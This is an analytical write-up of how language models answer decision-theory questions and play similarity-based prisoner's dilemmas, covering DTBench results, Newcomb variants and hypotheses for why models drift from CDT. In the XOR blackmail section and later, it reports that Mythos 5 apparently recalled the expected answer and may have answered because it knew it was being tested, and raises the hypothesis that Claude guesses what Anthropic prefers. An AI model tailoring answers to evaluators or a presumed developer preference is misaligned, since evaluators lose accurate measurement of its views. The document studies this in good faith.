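FDT therefore fits 100 of these choices, EDT 92 and CDT only 10. The EDT figure assumes the model gave EDT's answer in the two cases where it rejected FDT's. However, the model had chosen to consider FDT in all these transcripts, and no decision theory expert had labelled what FDT recommends on each question.

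One of the 12 transcripts concerns XOR blackmail, a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT. In the model's version, a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if either there is a scandal or the agent would pay on getting the letter, but not both. The agent gets the letter. Under EDT it should pay, because paying means there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Under CDT it should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

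FDT also refuses, because it compares policies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, or $105 million on average. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and loses $15 million on average.

Mythos 5 gave this argument and refused to pay. But it also recognised the problem, recalled that the paper favours refusing, and noted that the expected answer was no. Anthropic accepts that the model may have refused partly because it was aware of being tested. A model that remembers the paper could give FDT's answer without preferring FDT.

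An analysis of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, gives less support to the idea that models follow FDT. Emery Cooper, one of DTBench's developers, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside questions that also depend on something other than decision theory, there were 17:

| How the theories compare | Questions |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree | 13 |
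| Standard EDT differs from the other two | 2 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

A model that consistently followed FDT would disagree with EDT only on questions where the two theories give different answers, but 13 of these 17 disagreements are on questions where they give the same answer. One of the 13 is a disguised smoking lesion problem in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and a version of EDT that accepts the tickle defence both recommend smoking. Opus 4.7's answers therefore seem to reflect a mix of decision theories or some mistakes. Mythos 5 may be more consistent, or it may only look more consistent because Anthropic's figures cover only transcripts that discuss FDT. DTBench's developers tentatively plan to add questions that measure support for updateless theories separately.

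### Newcomb's problem with a smaller prize

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test in early 2026 of seven models: ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. ("Thirder" refers to a position on Sleeping Beauty, a separate probability puzzle.) Each model was asked for its "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem and its confidence in it. All seven chose one box, as every model had in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a similar survey from June 2025.

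People are much more divided than language models. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most popular answer at about 39%. The general public tends to split roughly evenly.

The 2026 test then replaced the million dollars with $1,001, an idea from Brian Tomasik. He had pointed out that a person unsure about decision theory might one-box simply because so much more money is at stake if one-boxing is right. With the usual prizes, choosing wrongly costs $999,000 if one-boxing is right and $1,000 if two-boxing is right. With the smaller prize, it costs $1 and $1,000 respectively. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini's answer became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

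The post suggests that models that switched were not reasoning from principle. But EDT and FDT also recommend switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. At 99% accuracy, the expected values are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

Lewis's formula puts the threshold at (1 + 1,000/1,001)/2, or about 99.95%. DeepSeek made this calculation and switched to two boxes, as EDT and FDT recommend. Grok got the same two figures but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends at that accuracy. Claude also stayed with one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is only right if the predictor never makes mistakes. It also wrote that the size of the original prize had been part of one-boxing's appeal. Staying with one box may therefore reflect a belief that the predictor is perfect, or just a habit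 of giving the familiar answer.

All the models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, most of them very confidently. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. An EDT agent would also make both choices if it accepted the tickle defence for smoking but lacked the self-knowledge to apply it to Newcomb's problem. Both problems are famous, so the models might just have learned which answers are popular online.

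The test was exploratory and relied mostly on single conversations. Two of the models ran in an account that may have stored the tester's preferences, although anonymous runs gave about the same results. The responses also depended on the wording. When the tester asked for the "right" answer instead, models usually objected to the idea that there is one.

### Cooperation with similar agents

Some researchers have had models make choices in games instead of asking for their opinions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player. The similarity score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the 2024 model GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

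Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This is close to what EDT recommends, though the exact threshold depends on what the score means. With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, there are two natural readings:

- If the score is the probability that both players make the same choice, EDT cooperates above 75%.
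- If it is the probability that the other player follows the agent's choice, and that player otherwise defects, EDT cooperates above 50%.

The models' written reasoning most often used the second reading.

The other two recent models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason, as a CDT agent would, that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but this rate fell to zero at higher scores. When the prompt specified which test the similarity score came from, Haiku cooperated more as the score rose.

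An automated judge looked for 17 kinds of justification in the models' reasoning. Self-interest was common for every model and at every similarity score, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of responses. This suggests the models cooperated because they expected to earn more, not because they cared about the other player.

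However, their choices often depended little on whether the score was good evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that similarity came from coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in that test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that followed EDT carefully would consider whether the score is evidence about the other player's choice, but some models may cooperate merely because the prompt mentions similarity.

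Other results are closer to what EDT would recommend. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the agents expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether both were the same model.

The researchers also measured how often pairs of models really agreed on various tests, and gave the models those scores before they played. The table shows how much of the possible gain over mutual defection the players achieved:

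| Source of the similarity score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% |
| Newcomb-like questions | 43% |
| Hard expert questions | 2% |

Agreement on Newcomb-like questions is probably the most relevant of these to a prisoner's dilemma, but it led to much less cooperation than agreement on personality questions. The models responded mainly to the size of the score, even though an agent with a similar personality won't necessarily make the same choice.

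### Stated views and choices in games

Models that give the same answer to Newcomb's problem can cooperate at very different rates in a prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all chose one box in the early-2026 test. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in the dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

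This could still be consistent, because the prompt described the opponent only as another player, so even an EDT or FDT agent might have had little reason to expect their choices to match. Repetition also gives a CDT agent a reason to cooperate, since defecting now may provoke defection later. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. CDT, EDT and FDT could all recommend this against an opponent whose choices are unrelated to the agent's.

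The similarity experiments are a better comparison, and in some cases they show models playing differently from the views they state. A model that followed FDT should distinguish a similarity score that tracks the other player's decision procedure from one based on coin tosses, but Gemini 3 Flash did not. The experiments mostly used smaller or cheaper models than the ones with the highest EDT scores, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5 would act on its stated preference for FDT.

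The dollars and points in these tests existed only in the prompt, and a model's choices had no effect on its later training. A choice in a game may therefore be just another way of stating an opinion. In training like Kimi's, by contrast, the score determines how the weights change. To test the gap between unscored and scored choices, a trainer could first record a model's opinions and its choices in unscored games, then check which better predicts how it plays at the start of training.

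### What else the attitude answers may reflect

The answers to some of DTBench's attitude questions also depend on issues besides decision theory. In one question, a programmer has asked an AI assistant whether a machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the model being tested is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four samples, which DTBench counts as the CDT answer. But a supporter of EDT might also answer no if they doubt that the programmer would care.

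Cooper calls such questions confounded. Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT on 16 of them, almost as many as the 17 in the table above. Cooper thinks Anthropic's graph of the trend probably includes them. If so, the graph understates how much the model agrees with EDT.

Models' answers may also reflect their estimate of what experts believe. One person who tested models on a range of philosophical questions found that telling them to ignore the consensus among philosophers made a big difference. Claude Fable 5 took two boxes under the standard wording and one box with this instruction. It named FDT as its favourite theory every time, and FDT recommends one box, so its answer under the standard wording conflicts with the theory it named. Asking for a "personal" answer, as the early-2026 test did, may have had a similar effect to telling models to ignore philosophers.

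Another hypothesis is that Claude predicts which answer Anthropic would like. The transcript in which Mythos 5 worked out the expected answer to XOR blackmail is consistent with this, but it is only one example, and the model was guessing what the question's writer wanted. The method that Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking would test this better. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying Anthropic favours CDT and another on documents saying it favours EDT, then compare the two copies' attitude answers.

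Deference makes it harder to interpret any single EDT score. It explains the trend only if newer models defer more to people who favour EDT or FDT, or less to academic philosophers.

### Why models have moved away from CDT

Mallen's argument is about how reward-seekers act. Still, given the trend in models' stated attitudes, it is unclear why training on reward pushed Kimi's opinions towards CDT but not those of other models.

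**Too little training against copies.** One of DTBench's developers suggested that companies may not yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. This would explain why training hasn't pushed models strongly towards CDT, but something else must have moved them in the other direction.

**Training text.** Several people who discussed the trend suspected that Anthropic trains its models on a lot of text from LessWrong, or on text that LessWrong has influenced. This would explain why the models favour FDT, which is much more popular there than among academic philosophers, and why they all take one box although the public is evenly split. But other companies' models show the trend too, and weaker models were presumably trained on many of the same arguments. Training text could still explain the trend if more capable models learn more from arguments that make up only a small part of their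 data, or are better at applying those arguments to new problems.

The June 2025 survey provides a little evidence of such a change. None of the models it tested cited FDT as their reason for one-boxing, whereas a year later Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts. But the prompts differed, and Mythos 5 was run at maximum effort.

**Better reasoning.** On this view, the models have become better at reasoning about decision theory and can now identify what is wrong with CDT. Anthropic's comparison of effort levels is the best evidence for this, because more thinking increased agreement with EDT without any change in the weights. The evidence from humans points the other way, since philosophers are more likely than the general public to take two boxes and have presumably thought about Newcomb's problem more. Extra thinking also gives a model more time to recall the literature and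 guess which answer the questioner expects, as Mythos 5 did with XOR blackmail. A useful test would be to repeat the comparison on a model trained without any text about FDT or LessWrong. If more thinking still led it away from CDT, better reasoning would be a much more convincing explanation.

**Cooperative multi-agent training.** One commenter on the 2026 correlations thought multi-agent training was the most likely cause, and noted that most known examples of it for language models are not adversarial. Team rewards might have this effect if models came to justify their cooperation with arguments from EDT or FDT. But the correlation between capability and agreement with EDT was already present in 2024, when companies were probably doing much less training of this kind. Cooperative training therefore probably didn't start the trend, though it may have strengthened it more recently. It also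 doesn't explain one-boxing very directly, since Newcomb's problem has no teammate.

**Imitation of other models.** Another commenter suggested that other companies, especially in China, train their models on Claude's output and so pick up its opinions. This could help explain why the trend appears across companies, but not where Claude's own opinions came from. The copying also can't be very exact, since DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes when the prize fell to $1,001 and Claude did not.

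The most plausible explanation combines several of these. Online writing contains arguments for FDT, more capable models are better at finding and applying them, and companies have done too little competitive training against copies to counteract this. Nobody has tested this combination. One commenter pointed out that companies are unlikely to have all trained for EDT on purpose, so the shift is probably a side effect of something else they did.

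Comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage of training could show which stage increases agreement with EDT. If agreement rises while a model is learning to predict text, the data is the likely cause. If it rises during reinforcement learning on solitary tasks such as mathematics, better reasoning becomes a more likely cause. If it rises only once the model starts to work with other agents, cooperative training would be the best explanation. Companies have the necessary checkpoints, and outside researchers could try the comparison on an open model such as Olmo 3, provided it understands the questions well enough for its answers to be informative.
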